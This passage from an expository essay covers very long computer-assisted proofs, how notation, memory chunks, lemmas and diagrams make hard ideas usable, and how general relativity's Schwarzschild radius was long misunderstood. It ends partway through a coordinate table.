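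Automated theorem provers could not solve the problem unaided, but when Benzmüller and colleagues gave them two definitions, including one of "inductive", several found the necessary lemmas and a short proof by themselves. In one variant, a prover needed only a few milliseconds. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) concludes that some problems can feasibly be proved only in a more expressive logic. People contributed well-chosen definitions, which are also one of the main ways that good notation shortens a proof.

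So the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof don't show that the Riemann hypothesis lacks a short explanation. But no system of axioms makes every proof short. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, argue from the known result that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether the usual axioms prove it. If we could calculate from a statement's length how long its shortest proof might be, a program could decide this by checking every proof up to that length. We therefore can't calculate any such limit, and for some short theorems even the shortest proof must be extremely long. Stronger axioms will shorten some of these proofs, but the stronger system will also have short theorems with only extremely long proofs.

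Adopting the theorem itself as an axiom also shortens its proof to one line, but that proof explains nothing. A new axiom or definition helps people understand a theorem only if they can use it for other things too.

### The four-colour theorem

Several famous machine proofs are too long for anyone to read in full. The theorem behind each one may have no short proof, or it may have one that nobody has found.

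To prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. If it had a country with only three neighbours, we could remove that country and colour the remaining, smaller map with four colours. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving a colour for the country when we put it back. Four colours would then be enough for the whole map, so the smallest map that needs five can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call a pattern *reducible* if an argument of this kind, often much more complicated, shows that the smallest map needing five colours can't contain it. To complete the proof, they need a list of reducible patterns such that every map contains at least one.

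Alfred Kempe thought he had such a list in 1879. Every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours, and he believed he had dealt with each case. Eleven years later Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbours. *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) describes how mathematicians then began to replace that case with larger patterns. Appel and Haken ended up with 1,482 patterns and needed a computer to check them.

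The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a mathematician should be able to survey a proof from beginning to end. Nobody could survey the computer proof of the four color theorem, so in his view people believed the theorem partly because of an experiment, which was running the computer. He argued that accepting the theorem as proved meant changing what "proof" means. Georges Gonthier's later formal proof removes most of the doubt about whether the computer made a mistake, but it doesn't make the cases any easier to survey.

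The number of patterns has changed since 1976. Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut it to 633 in 1997. John Steinberger later used 2,822 because he allowed only a simpler type of reducible pattern. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, use more than 8,200 to prove the stronger result that a large map can be simplified in many places, not just one. This lets a computer colour large maps much faster than before. Their programs sort more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods into groups, which a powerful machine can check in a couple of hours.

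Different proofs use such different lists that no particular list can be the reason the theorem is true. But every proof may need some long list. Inoue and colleagues write that every correct proof so far has relied on a computer to check cases that people could not reliably check by hand. After 50 years, this is some evidence that every proof needs a large case analysis, or at least that a proof without one would need ideas nobody has had.

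Inoue and colleagues do not regard their proof as opaque. They use a computer where the code for a case analysis is easier to understand than the same analysis done by hand, and they intend people to read and verify everything except the running of the programs. A reader who does so will understand why a finite check is enough to prove the theorem, but still won't know why every case passes, only that the computer found no exception.

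### The Boolean Pythagorean triples

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered 100 dollars to anyone who could settle whether the whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that they cannot. A suitable colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

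The same kind of argument is short enough to do in one's head when sums replace squares. Suppose each number from 1 to 5 is coloured red or blue so that no a + b = c is all one colour, where a and b may be equal. Say 1 is red. Then 2 is blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 is red, because 2 + 2 = 4. Both 3 and 5 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 4 = 5. But then 2 + 3 = 5 is all blue, so no such colouring exists.

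Heule and colleagues turned the Pythagorean triples problem into a logical formula. One program split the formula into a million subproblems, and a satisfiability solver ruled out a colouring in each. This took two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a formally verified checker later confirmed a reconstructed version of the proof. The result is therefore about as certain as the translation of the problem into logic.

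Much of that size comes from the search. Heule and colleagues expected to need about 300,000 processor-hours with the solver's standard settings, but needed only 35,000 after adjusting a few constants by hand. The reconstructed proof took up 175 terabytes in one format and 389 in another.

This proof is not random in Kolmogorov's sense, although Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". The 19-line program that wrote out the problem, together with the solving software, is enough to generate the whole proof again. Because the proof has this short description but takes about four years of processor time to generate from it, it looks much more like one of Bennett's deep strings than like a list of coin tosses.

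The colouring's failure at 7,825 can be partly explained. That number is the largest member of two triples, because 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825². In every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, while 625 and 7,800 have the other. Whichever colour 7,825 gets, it completes a triple of that colour. This last step is easy to follow, but the only reason the proof gives for why those four numbers must have those colours is that the solver ruled out everything else.

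There may well be a better explanation of why a limit exists than of why it is 7,825. For sums, Issai Schur proved in 1916 that there is a limit for any number of colours, with a short argument that doesn't require finding the limit. Someone might do the same for Pythagorean triples, but the exact number could still have no explanation except the case-by-case check. Heule and colleagues leave open whether a human-readable proof exists. They also consider the bleaker possibility that a limit exists for every number of colours, but the proofs grow so fast as colours are added that no single proof from the usual axioms of mathematics covers them all.

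### Wolfram's axiom for logic

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". All three can be built from a single operation, Nand, where a·b means "not both a and b". In January 2000 Wolfram found that all of Boolean algebra follows from one equation:

((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c

Checking that Nand satisfies this equation is easy, since there are only eight combinations of true and false to try. Deriving everything else from the equation is hard. Wolfram had sent a list of 25 candidates to the logicians William McCune and Robert Veroff. According to *A single axiom for Boolean algebra* (Burris, Roberts and Le Floch, 2025), McCune and Veroff published a proof for a close relative of this equation in June 2000 and, with more co-authors, a proof for this one in 2002.

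The shortest description of a subject can be much harder to understand than a longer one. No single axiom in Nand is shorter than the equation, but it is a bad way to learn logic. Students start from a longer list of laws, such as the law that "a and b" means the same as "b and a", because they can see what each law means and how to use it.

Wolfram's 2025 essay *Who Can Understand the Proof?* is about his failure to understand why the axiom works. The full proof has 307 steps. Just showing that a·b = b·a takes 104 steps, or 83,314 using only the axiom and no lemmas. He looked for a better notation by naming the most common expressions, but this barely shortened anything. He then had his software prove 1,341 other facts about Nand and found 49 lemmas that appeared in every proof. Taking those lemmas for granted cut the 104 steps to 51, which were no easier to follow. The language models he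 asked for help at the start of 2025 produced either wrong proofs or vague essays.

He says nobody has made much progress on the proof in 25 years. He suspects that the theorem is computationally irreducible and "just happens to be true", but he has published the problem as a challenge and says a new abstraction might solve it. He compares this to cubic equations, where the best way to find ordinary solutions is sometimes to use complex numbers that cancel out at the end.

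His experiments give some reason to doubt that the present proof is the best available. When he generated thousands of lemmas he knew were provable in two steps, his software usually found four-step proofs. Other provers give similar results for the axiom itself, but they search in broadly similar ways.

Mathematicians have also simplified other machine proofs. *Vanquishing the XCB Question* reports shortening a proof about another single axiom in logic from 71 steps to 25. In *Studying Algebraic Structures using Prover9 and Mace4* (2019), a prover took almost seven hours to find a 624-step proof in algebra. The researchers picked out useful lemmas from it and ran the prover again, repeating this until they had a small set of lemmas from which the prover could derive the theorem in a fraction of a second. They then wrote a proof that people can read. *Ken Kunen* (2011), an essay on the mathematician,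 calls the duty to do this sort of work, where reasonable, the "Humanization Imperative".

Wolfram's pessimism about his axiom may still be justified, since the same methods have not worked on it. One readable proof would show that he is wrong, but showing that he is right would be much harder, because someone would have to rule out every shorter proof, including those that use definitions nobody has thought of yet.

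## How notation and diagrams make hard ideas usable

People may find a theory's facts far easier to use in a new notation, even though the notation adds no facts. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, distinguish two kinds of equivalence. Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if a person could work out everything in either one from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is quick and easy to draw from the other. A phone book sorted by name and one sorted by number contain the same information, but looking up a friend is quick only in the first.

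AlphaFold's weights may contain the same information as a readable theory of protein folding, but a person can't draw conclusions from them as easily. People who hope that opaque discoveries will become understandable are largely hoping for a better way to represent them.

### Moving work from memory to paper

To multiply 73 by 27, most people work out 73 × 7 = 511 and 73 × 20 = 1,460, then add them to get 1,971. This takes only four single-digit multiplications (7 × 3, 7 × 7, 2 × 3 and 2 × 7), plus some care about where to write the results.

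In Roman numerals the problem is LXXIII × XXVII. There are six symbols in the first number and five in the second, so multiplying each by each takes 30 small products. Grouping them gives:

| Product | Result |
|---|---|
| LXXIII × XX | MCCCCLX |
| LXXIII × V | CCCLXV |
| LXXIII × II | CXXXXVI |
| Total | MDCCCCLXXI |

The addition at the end is easy. You put all the symbols in one pile and trade them in, for example two Ls for a C. The multiplication is harder because you have to remember that L times V is CCL, which you can't work out from the shapes of L and V.

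Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, explain such differences by which parts of a number a person can see on the page. In most systems, each part of a numeral has a base value (how many) and a power (of what, such as tens or hundreds). The middle 4 in 447, for example, means four tens. Arabic numerals show the base value by the digit's shape and the power by its position. Ancient Greek numerals used a single letter for both, so tau meant 300, but no part of the letter showed the three or the hundred.

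Zhang and Norman then divide the multiplication of two such terms into five steps. For 70 × 20, they are:

1. Find the power of ten in each term (1 and 1).
2. Add the powers (2).
3. Find the base values (7 and 2).
4. Multiply the base values (14).
5. Attach the power to the product (1,400).

With Arabic numerals, a person can do steps 1, 2 and 5 by looking at positions on the page. Only steps 3 and 4 require memory, to recall what the digits mean and what the multiplication table says. In Greek numerals the same problem is omicron times kappa, and the person has to do all five steps mentally.

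Zhang and Norman count steps here rather than timing people. Their conclusion that Arabic numerals are more efficient assumes that it takes more effort to use information held in the head than information on the page. Anyone who has tried long multiplication without a pencil will probably accept that assumption. In *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems*, Zhang and Norman (1995) build a general model on the same idea, in which people do arithmetic by combining what they remember with what they see.

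Any notation still requires people to remember some things, and a change that saves effort in one place can add it in another. A larger base makes numerals shorter but the multiplication table longer. In base ten the table has 45 entries, leaving out zero and counting 3 × 7 and 7 × 3 once. In base 60, which the Babylonians used, it has 1,770. Babylonian scribes kept multiplication tables on clay tablets.

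### Learned patterns as single chunks

Whatever isn't on the page has to fit into working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated its capacity at about four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that memory handles as one unit because the person has learned the pattern. For example, someone who knows the abbreviations in BBCNASAFBI can remember it as three chunks instead of ten separate letters.

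Notation can supply chunks, which are groups of items that people remember as one. In its discussion of working memory, an online psychology textbook describes a 1954 experiment in which the psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to turn each group of four binary digits into a single symbol. He could normally repeat about ten binary digits in a row. Once the conversion was automatic, he could repeat about 40, because he still had only about ten symbols to remember.

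*Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) reviews the best-known evidence that experts rely on chunks, which comes from chess. Masters who look at a position for five to ten seconds can recall it almost perfectly, while novices remember three or four pieces. When William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test in 1973 with pieces placed at random, players of every strength did poorly, though later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage even then. The masters' advantage therefore comes mostly from having learned a great many patterns that occur in real games, such as a castled king behind its pawns, each of which they can remember as a single chunk.

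Researchers have found the same effect in other fields. The most experienced programmers in one experiment recalled 18 lines of a real program but only six of a scrambled one. Bridge experts remember a hand much better than weaker players do when it is sorted by suit, but no better when it is unsorted.

What people see in a pattern also depends on what they expect to do with it. Go and gomoku use the same board and stones, but in go a player tries to surround the opponent's stones and in gomoku to get five in a row. Eisenstadt and Kareev taught people both games and asked them to memorise a go position and a gomoku position, which were really the same position turned 90 degrees with the colours swapped. People who thought they were looking at go remembered almost twice as many of the stones that mattered for go, and the reverse happened when they thought it was gomoku.

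Chunks also save calculation. Over five weeks, another researcher, Rayner, watched beginners at gomoku stop working through their moves and start looking for arrangements they knew to be winning. One harmless-looking arrangement of four stones leads to a win through a sequence of 11 moves. A player who recognises it can foresee the win without going through the sequence. That foresight is part of understanding, but the player may still be unable to say why the arrangement wins.

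The most extreme case is a student and long-distance runner called S.F. An experimenter read him digits at one per second. If he repeated a list correctly, the next was one digit longer, and if he didn't, it was one digit shorter. He began with an ordinary span of seven digits. Chase and Ericsson (1979) reported that he reached 38 after about six months and 70 a year later. Over two years and 264 sessions, his best was 82.

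S.F. did this largely by turning groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492, for instance, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He also learned a fixed scheme for keeping the groups in order. Chase and Ericsson conclude that he stored the groups in long-term memory and could retrieve them quickly, so working memory no longer limited how many digits he could recall. They then taught his system to a second person, who reached 68 digits.

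But S.F. had not improved his memory in general. When the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, his span fell back to about six. People may still be able to understand a machine-found theory with many parts if they can learn its recurring patterns. But if those patterns resemble nothing they already know, even the best experts can hold only a handful of items in mind at first.

### Definitions and lemmas

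Definitions let people write long things briefly. Start with x and make each new term the square of the last:

y₁ = x · x
y₂ = y₁ · y₁
y₃ = y₂ · y₂

Suppose y₁ = x · x, y₂ = y₁ · y₁, and so on, with each line multiplying the previous result by itself. After ten lines, y₁₀ is x¹⁰²⁴. The ten lines contain ten multiplications, but writing x¹⁰²⁴ out as x · x · x and so on takes 1,023. Each new line doubles the length of the written-out version, and the twentieth line passes the millionth power.

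Lemmas, which are results proved for use in a larger proof, save work for the same reason. If a lemma has a 100-line proof and the main argument uses it 50 times, proving it each time would take 5,000 lines.

In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen showed that anything provable with lemmas in first-order logic is also provable without them. He called a step that uses a lemma a *cut*, and his *cut-elimination theorem* gives a procedure for removing the cuts from any proof. Lemmas can still make proofs much shorter. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently described series of theorems that have short proofs with lemmas, but whose shortest proofs without lemmas grow in length like a tower of powers that gets taller from one theorem to the next.

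A version of Boolos's problem shows where such growth comes from. Suppose again that a property P holds for the first number, this time 0, and that whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next.

We can now call a number k *good* if, whenever P holds for a number m, it also holds for m + 2ᵏ. Zero is good because 2⁰ is 1, and we already know that if P holds for a number, it holds for the next. If k is good, then k + 1 is good too, because adding 2ᵏ twice is the same as adding 2ᵏ⁺¹. So it takes only ten steps to show that 10 is good, and since P holds for 0, one more step shows that it holds for 2¹⁰, which is 1,024.

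Like P, goodness holds for 0 and passes from each number to the next. We can therefore repeat the trick with "good" in place of P, then again with the new property. Each round takes one definition and a short lemma, and adds a level to the tower. After four rounds, two ordinary steps are enough to prove that P holds for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number of almost 20,000 digits. Without lemmas, the proof would need more steps than there are atoms in the universe.

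Gentzen's procedure only removes lemmas. Nobody has an efficient general method for finding the lemmas that would most shorten a given proof, and a shorter proof isn't always clearer, as Wolfram found with his axiom for logic.

### Diagrams

Physicists use lemmas too, often without noticing. Anyone who has studied mechanics knows that an ideal rope over an ideal pulley has the same tension on both sides. Larkin and Simon point out that this is really a theorem, which one could derive from Newton's laws, but experts simply apply it. Their main example needs it several times:

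*A weight hangs from the left end of a rope that runs over pulley A. The right end of that rope helps to support a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling. Pulley C supports the second weight jointly with the first rope. If nothing moves, how many times heavier is the second weight than the first?*

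Everyone Larkin and Simon watched drew a sketch, which makes the answer easy to find. If the first weight is 1, the first rope has tension 1 on both sides of pulley A, so pulley A pulls down with a force of 2. The second rope therefore has tension 2 throughout, and two stretches of it hold up pulley C, so pulley C supports 4. The first rope supports another 1, so the second weight is 5.

To find out why the sketch helps, Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of simple statements and the physics as four rules. They counted how many items a program would have to check to solve the problem if it searched the list in a fixed order. The seven inferences took 138 checks. The last inference alone took 31, because the program had to make sure no other rope was holding the second weight.

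Next they gave each item a location, as in a drawing. The program could read everything at one location at once and move to a neighbouring one. It used the same rules and made the same seven inferences, but needed almost no search because it never had more than two neighbours to choose from.

The exact figure of 138 depends on how the program searches, and a person might search more cleverly. But the comparison isolates one benefit of a diagram, which is that it groups facts people need to use together. Another benefit is that an object's location identifies it, so people don't need to keep track of its name. In the list, the program can tell that two statements concern the same rope only by matching labels.

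Drawing a diagram also makes visible some facts that aren't stated in the problem. For example, a line that crosses two parallel lines creates eight angles. Someone working only from a written description would have to infer each angle and how the angles are related, but anyone who draws the three lines can see them.

Diagrams can help even when the subject isn't spatial. Economists plot the price of a product against its quantity, with one line for how much people will buy and another for how much firms will sell. A tax of a dollar per item moves the sellers' line up by a dollar. The new crossing point shows at a glance that the price has risen by less than a dollar and that people buy less. Physicists also use Feynman diagrams to organise calculations about particles.

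Leaving out information can be just as useful. Djajadikerta gives the example of the London Underground map in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*. Until 1933, the map showed stations in their true positions, so the central stations were too crowded to read while the suburbs took up most of the page. Harry Beck redrew it with evenly spaced stations, like a circuit diagram. This made train journeys easier to plan, but it also distorted distances, so the map became worse for deciding whether to walk.

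Researchers know less about how diagrams help people think than these examples might suggest. In *External Cognition*, Scaife and Rogers quote two psychologists who complained in 1992 that countless experiments had shown that pictures help readers, yet "no one has a clear idea of the cognitive processes" responsible. Scaife and Rogers think the complaint applies equally to learning and problem solving with any kind of graphic.

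### What makes a notation good

Kenneth Iverson, who designed the programming language APL partly as an improvement on mathematical notation, gave the best-known list of criteria. Iverson (1979), in *Notation as a Tool of Thought*, lists five properties of a good notation:

- It can easily express the ideas that come up in a problem, including those that come up only while solving it.
- It is suggestive, meaning that the form of one expression leads people to think of others.
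- It lets people put details out of sight.
- It is economical, so that a small vocabulary covers many ideas.
- It lends itself to formal proof.

He added two advantages of programming languages: a computer can execute them, and they have the same meaning whatever the topic. Mathematicians, by contrast, often use one symbol for different things in different fields.

An example from his lecture, using the lists 2, 3, 5 and 2, 1, 2, shows what he meant by suggestive and economical. If the lists are prices and quantities, multiplying each pair and adding the results gives the total cost, 17. If they are distances to and from three places where a lorry could change loads, adding each pair and taking the smallest result gives the length of the shortest route, 4. If they are prime numbers and exponents, raising each prime to its exponent and multiplying the results gives the number with that factorisation,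 300.

These calculations look unrelated in ordinary notation, but in APL each consists of two operations with a full stop between them, such as +.× for the total cost. A person who has learned one will naturally wonder what other pairs of operations do, and some of those pairs are useful.

The criteria can conflict. Iverson observed that a notation becomes more useful as it covers more topics, but less useful as its vocabulary and grammar grow. APL's economy also makes its programs notoriously hard for newcomers to read, and APL never replaced ordinary algebra.

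The Lean code for the Riemann proof does well on some of these criteria, since it is unambiguous, a computer can run it, and it is a formal proof. But it is far too long to be economical, and nobody has yet found an expression in it that would lead a mathematician to a new idea. Lean lets users define terms and hide details, so these shortcomings are mainly the fault of the proof.

### Whether AI could supply new notation

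People invented all the notations discussed so far, but AI systems might help to invent more. Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen proposed this in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), an essay on what they call artificial intelligence augmentation. They contrast using computers to answer people's problems with using them to give people new operations and representations, which people eventually come to think with, as they do with words, maps and algebra. Carter and Nielsen call such operations and representations *cognitive technologies*.

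The main example in "Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence" is a tool for designing fonts. A 64-by-64-pixel picture of a letter takes 4,096 numbers to describe, but a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learned to produce one from just 40. To make a "bold" control, the software averages the 40 numbers for several bold fonts, does the same for several ordinary ones, and subtracts the ordinary average from the bold one. Adding some of this difference to any font's numbers makes the font bolder. Users can make other controls the same way by choosing different examples, such as fonts with and without serifs.

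When the tool makes a capital A bolder, it thickens the lines and also lowers the crossbar, which keeps the enclosed space at the top from filling up. Professional designers do this because it makes the letter easier to read. Nobody had programmed the rule, so the network must have learned it from the fonts it was trained on.

The tool does not state the rule, however. Carter and Nielsen noticed it by looking at the letters, and they could explain it because designers already understood it. They say a better system would find its own important principles and present them clearly, and that their examples are "just barely beginning to do this". A network can also learn unwanted associations. A control that researchers made for adding smiles to pictures of faces also made the faces look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training pictures were smiling.

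Carter and Nielsen also warn against judging a new representation by how easy it is at first. When Feynman presented his diagrams in 1948, they baffled his audience, and physicists preferred a rival approach that looked more familiar. If a machine produced an equally good notation today, the first people to see it might well dismiss it. But a useless notation would also seem strange, so strangeness is not evidence that a notation is good.

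Djajadikerta also wants AI that helps people devise new conceptual vocabularies, but he argues that current training works against this. A system that learns to predict data will tend to keep the categories people used to record it. In the 1840s, William Farr's records showed that cholera killed more Londoners on low ground, and Farr blamed bad air. A program trained on those records could have predicted the next outbreak fairly well, but it would have had no variable for a microbe in the water.

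### Where notation stops helping

Notation can shorten only what has repeated structure. The ten lines that produce x¹⁰²⁴ work because all 1,024 factors are the same. If the factors were 1,024 unrelated numbers, no set of definitions could replace listing them. For the same reason, a new notation can't shorten a table of coin tosses much. Wolfram's attempt to shorten his proof by naming its most common expressions may have failed because the proof contains too little repetition, or because he didn't look for the kind of repetition that would have helped.

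New notation also takes a long time to learn. Larkin and Simon mention physics professors who complain that their students refuse to draw diagrams. The students may have a good reason, since a diagram is useless to someone who hasn't learned what to infer from it. Knowing the content doesn't help much either. A person who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic will struggle with the same text in Roman letters. Most students take years to reach the tensor notation of general relativity because they have to learn so much other mathematics first.

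A community can take far longer to accept a notation than a student takes to learn it. Mathematicians once called negative numbers absurd. According to *Language as an intellectual tool* (1991), Fibonacci explained them as debts in 1202, but another 400 years passed before anyone drew them on a number line. Children now learn them at school. This supports the view that strange ideas become familiar, but gives no reason to expect that to happen quickly.

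The most serious limit is that people can use symbols correctly without understanding them. In an experiment published in 1981, John Clement and colleagues asked engineering students to write an equation for the statement that there are six times as many students as professors at a university. More than a third got it wrong, usually by writing 6S = P, which means there are six times as many professors as students. Engineering students can solve far harder equations, but they had learned the rules for manipulating expressions more thoroughly than what the expressions mean.

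This danger comes from the same thing that makes notation useful. Iverson quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who praised good notation for "relieving the brain of all unnecessary work". People who no longer have to think about why a method works may never find out, even if they are experts. From the 1680s, mathematicians used Gottfried Leibniz's notation for calculus, with its infinitely small quantities dx and dy, to solve many problems in physics. But they could not satisfactorily explain what dx was, as critics such as George Berkeley pointed out. Mathematicians worked this way for generations before calculus was given a rigorous foundation in the nineteenth century.

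## General relativity: an unfamiliar mathematics that became teachable

General relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in November 1915, is the usual example of a strange theory that became familiar. It baffled many physicists at first, and undergraduates now take courses in it. But for more than 40 years, most physicists misinterpreted one of its simplest results, even though its formula fits on one line.

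### What was hard in 1915

In Newton's theory, the sun pulls on the earth across empty space. In Einstein's, matter curves space and time, and a body that nothing pushes follows the straightest possible path. If two people start a kilometre apart on the equator and both walk due north without turning, they get closer together until they collide at the pole. It looks as if something attracted them, but the only cause is the shape of the earth. Gravity works in a similar way, except that time is curved too.

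Coordinates were another difficulty. On a flat map, if two points differ by 3 in one direction and 4 in the other, they are 5 apart. Longitude doesn't work like this. One degree of it is 111 kilometres at the equator, 56 kilometres at latitude 60° and nothing at all at the pole, so the number means little without a rule for turning it into a distance. Einstein's theory lets people label events with almost any four numbers they like and puts the physics into the rule, which physicists call the *metric*. On a surface with coordinates x₁ and x₂, it gives the distance ds between neighbouring points:

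ds² = g₁₁dx₁² + 2g₁₂dx₁dx₂ + g₂₂dx₂²

The three g's can vary from place to place. On a flat map, g₁₁ and g₂₂ are 1 and g₁₂ is 0, which gives Pythagoras's theorem. Space-time has four dimensions and needs ten g's, which in Einstein's theory also describe gravity.

### Where the mathematics came from

Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out such rules for surfaces in the 1820s, and Bernhard Riemann extended the idea to any number of dimensions in an 1854 lecture. Norton (2024), in *Einstein Against Singularities*, describes a separate tradition that studied the formulas for their own sake. In 1869 Elwin Christoffel asked when a change of variables can turn one such formula into another, and he mentioned geometry only on his last page. Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita built on this in 1900 with a general method for writing equations that keep their form when the variables change. They applied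 it to heat and electricity as well as geometry.

Einstein needed such a method because his coordinates were arbitrary, but he didn't know it existed. When he moved back to Zurich in 1912, he turned to Marcel Grossmann, a friend from his student days who had become a professor of geometry. Sauer (2013), in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, quotes a classmate who remembered Einstein saying, "Grossmann, you have to help me, or else I'll go crazy!" That October Einstein wrote to another physicist that he had gained enormous respect for mathematics, and that he had until then considered its subtler parts a luxury.

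Grossmann found Ricci and Levi-Civita's work, adapted it and gave the word "tensor" its present meaning. A tensor is a set of quantities that change together in a fixed way when the coordinates change. If the quantities are all zero in one coordinate system, they are zero in every other, so a tensor equation that is true for one observer is true for all.

Einstein and Grossmann still didn't know which equation to write. Einstein's notebook from that winter has Grossmann's name beside the tensor that measures curvature. According to Sauer, Einstein at one point wrote down what was in effect the correct equation for weak gravity, then gave it up because it seemed to conflict with his physical requirements. In 1913 he and Grossmann published a theory with the wrong field equations. Einstein finished the theory in four papers in November 1915, the first of which used another candidate that the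 two had rejected.

### One line, ten equations

In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann still wrote out a summation sign wherever they added up terms. In 1916 Einstein noticed that any index he summed over appeared twice in the same term, so he could leave out the sign. With this convention, the metric of space-time is:

ds² = gᵢⱼ dxᵢ dxⱼ

Without it, or any other shorthand, the metric is:

ds² = g₁₁dx₁² + g₂₂dx₂² + g₃₃dx₃² + g₄₄dx₄² + 2g₁₂dx₁dx₂ + 2g₁₃dx₁dx₃ + 2g₁₄dx₁dx₄ + 2g₂₃dx₂dx₃ + 2g₂₄dx₂dx₄ + 2g₃₄dx₃dx₄

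The theory's central law, the field equation, is also one line. Senovilla and Garfinkle (2014), in *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem*, give it in the form that includes Λ, a constant Einstein added in 1917:

Rᵢⱼ − ½R gᵢⱼ + Λgᵢⱼ = (8πG/c⁴) Tᵢⱼ

The left side describes curvature and the right side describes matter and energy. G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Here i and j appear only once in each term, so there is nothing to add up, and the line stands for a separate equation for each choice of i and j from 1 to 4. That makes 16 equations, but swapping i and j changes nothing, so only ten are different. These ten are coupled, since each can involve all ten g's, so in general nobody can solve them one at a time.

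Each Rᵢⱼ is also an abbreviation. Physicists usually define it using quantities named after Christoffel, and written out this way, a single Rᵢⱼ is a sum of 40 terms, of which 8 are derivatives of those quantities and 32 are products of them. Each of Christoffel's quantities is a sum of 12 terms containing the g's and their rates of change. Substituting these sums gives 4,800 terms for one Rᵢⱼ, before any cancel or combine. Nobody could think about gravity by looking at such an expression, but a physicist can treat Rᵢⱼ as a single chunk.

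### The sphere where the formula broke down

The astronomer Karl Schwarzschild found the first exact solution only weeks after Einstein's final paper. It describes the empty space around a spherical mass:

ds² = −(1 − 2m/r)dt² + dr²/(1 − 2m/r) + r²(dθ² + sin²θ dφ²)

Here t is time, r is related to the distance from the centre, and θ and φ work like latitude and longitude. The mass m is expressed as a length, and the speed of light is 1. When r equals 2m, the number in front of dt² is zero and the number in front of dr² is infinite. This value of r is the Schwarzschild radius, which is about 3 kilometres for the sun. The formula holds only in empty space, so the zero and the infinity would arise only if the whole sun shrank to that radius.

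An infinity in a formula may mean that the physics breaks down, or only that the coordinates are badly chosen. Longitude, for example, is undefined at the North Pole, where all the meridians meet, even though the Earth's surface is ordinary there. The infinity at the Schwarzschild radius also turned out to result only from the choice of coordinates.

Evidence for this appeared in 1921, when Paul Painlevé and Allvar Gullstrand independently found coordinates without the infinity, according to *Bridging time across null horizons* (2025). But according to *Black-Hole Solutions to Einstein's Equations in the Presence of Matter* (2010), nobody remarked on this advantage, and physicists dismissed such coordinates because the formula for switching to them was infinite at the radius. Others calculated the paths of falling particles and found that the particles seemed to stop there.

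In Paris in April 1922, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked Einstein what would happen if a mass were that concentrated. Norton reports that Einstein seemed taken aback, called it an "unimaginable misfortune" for the theory and joked about the "Hadamard catastrophe". Two days later Einstein returned with an argument that it could not happen, because the pressure at the centre of the mass would become infinite first.

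Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and cosmologist, showed in 1933 that the singularity was "fictitious", a result of insisting on coordinates in which the field never changes. Einstein still treated it as real in a 1935 paper with Nathan Rosen. In 1939 Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder calculated that a collapsing star would pass through the radius in a finite time by its own clocks, though a distant observer would see it slow down and never reach it. Einstein published a paper the same year arguing that matter could not get dense enough for this to happen.

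Senovilla and Garfinkle find it mysterious that the confusion lasted so long after Lemaître. Norton attributes Einstein's part in it to his working in Christoffel's tradition, in which the formula comes first and geometry is only an aid. Einstein allowed only coordinate changes that match old values to new ones one to one. Schwarzschild's coordinates assign infinitely many values of t to a single event, just as a globe assigns every longitude to the pole, so no such change can repair them. A geometer would discard the coordinates at that point, but Einstein kept the formula, partly because he expected the field of a mass to be static.

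Einstein knew of the other view, because Felix Klein, a leading geometer, had explained it to him in 1918 when they discussed a similar case. Grossmann had written in 1913 that he was deliberately leaving out geometrical aids because he thought they did little to clarify the concepts. The notation that made the theory possible therefore came with a way of thinking that made one of the theory's main consequences hard to see.

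Norton's account is convincing for Einstein, but it can't fully explain everyone else's thinking. It probably also mattered that physicists assumed the radius always lay deep inside a real star, where the formula didn't apply, so few of them had reason to worry about it.

### New coordinates and diagrams

David Finkelstein cleared up much of the problem in 1958 with coordinates that Arthur Eddington had already used in 1924 for another purpose. He replaced t with a new time:

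T = t + 2m ln(r/2m − 1)

The extra term makes light travelling towards the centre move at a constant speed. The table compares the speeds of light in the two systems, with a minus sign for motion towards the centre. Schwarzschild's values at 2m are limits.

| Distance r | Aimed outward, time t | Aimed inward, time t | Aimed outward, time T | Aimed inward, time T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6m | 2/3 | −2/3 | 1/2 | −1 |
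| 4m | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1 |
| 2m | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
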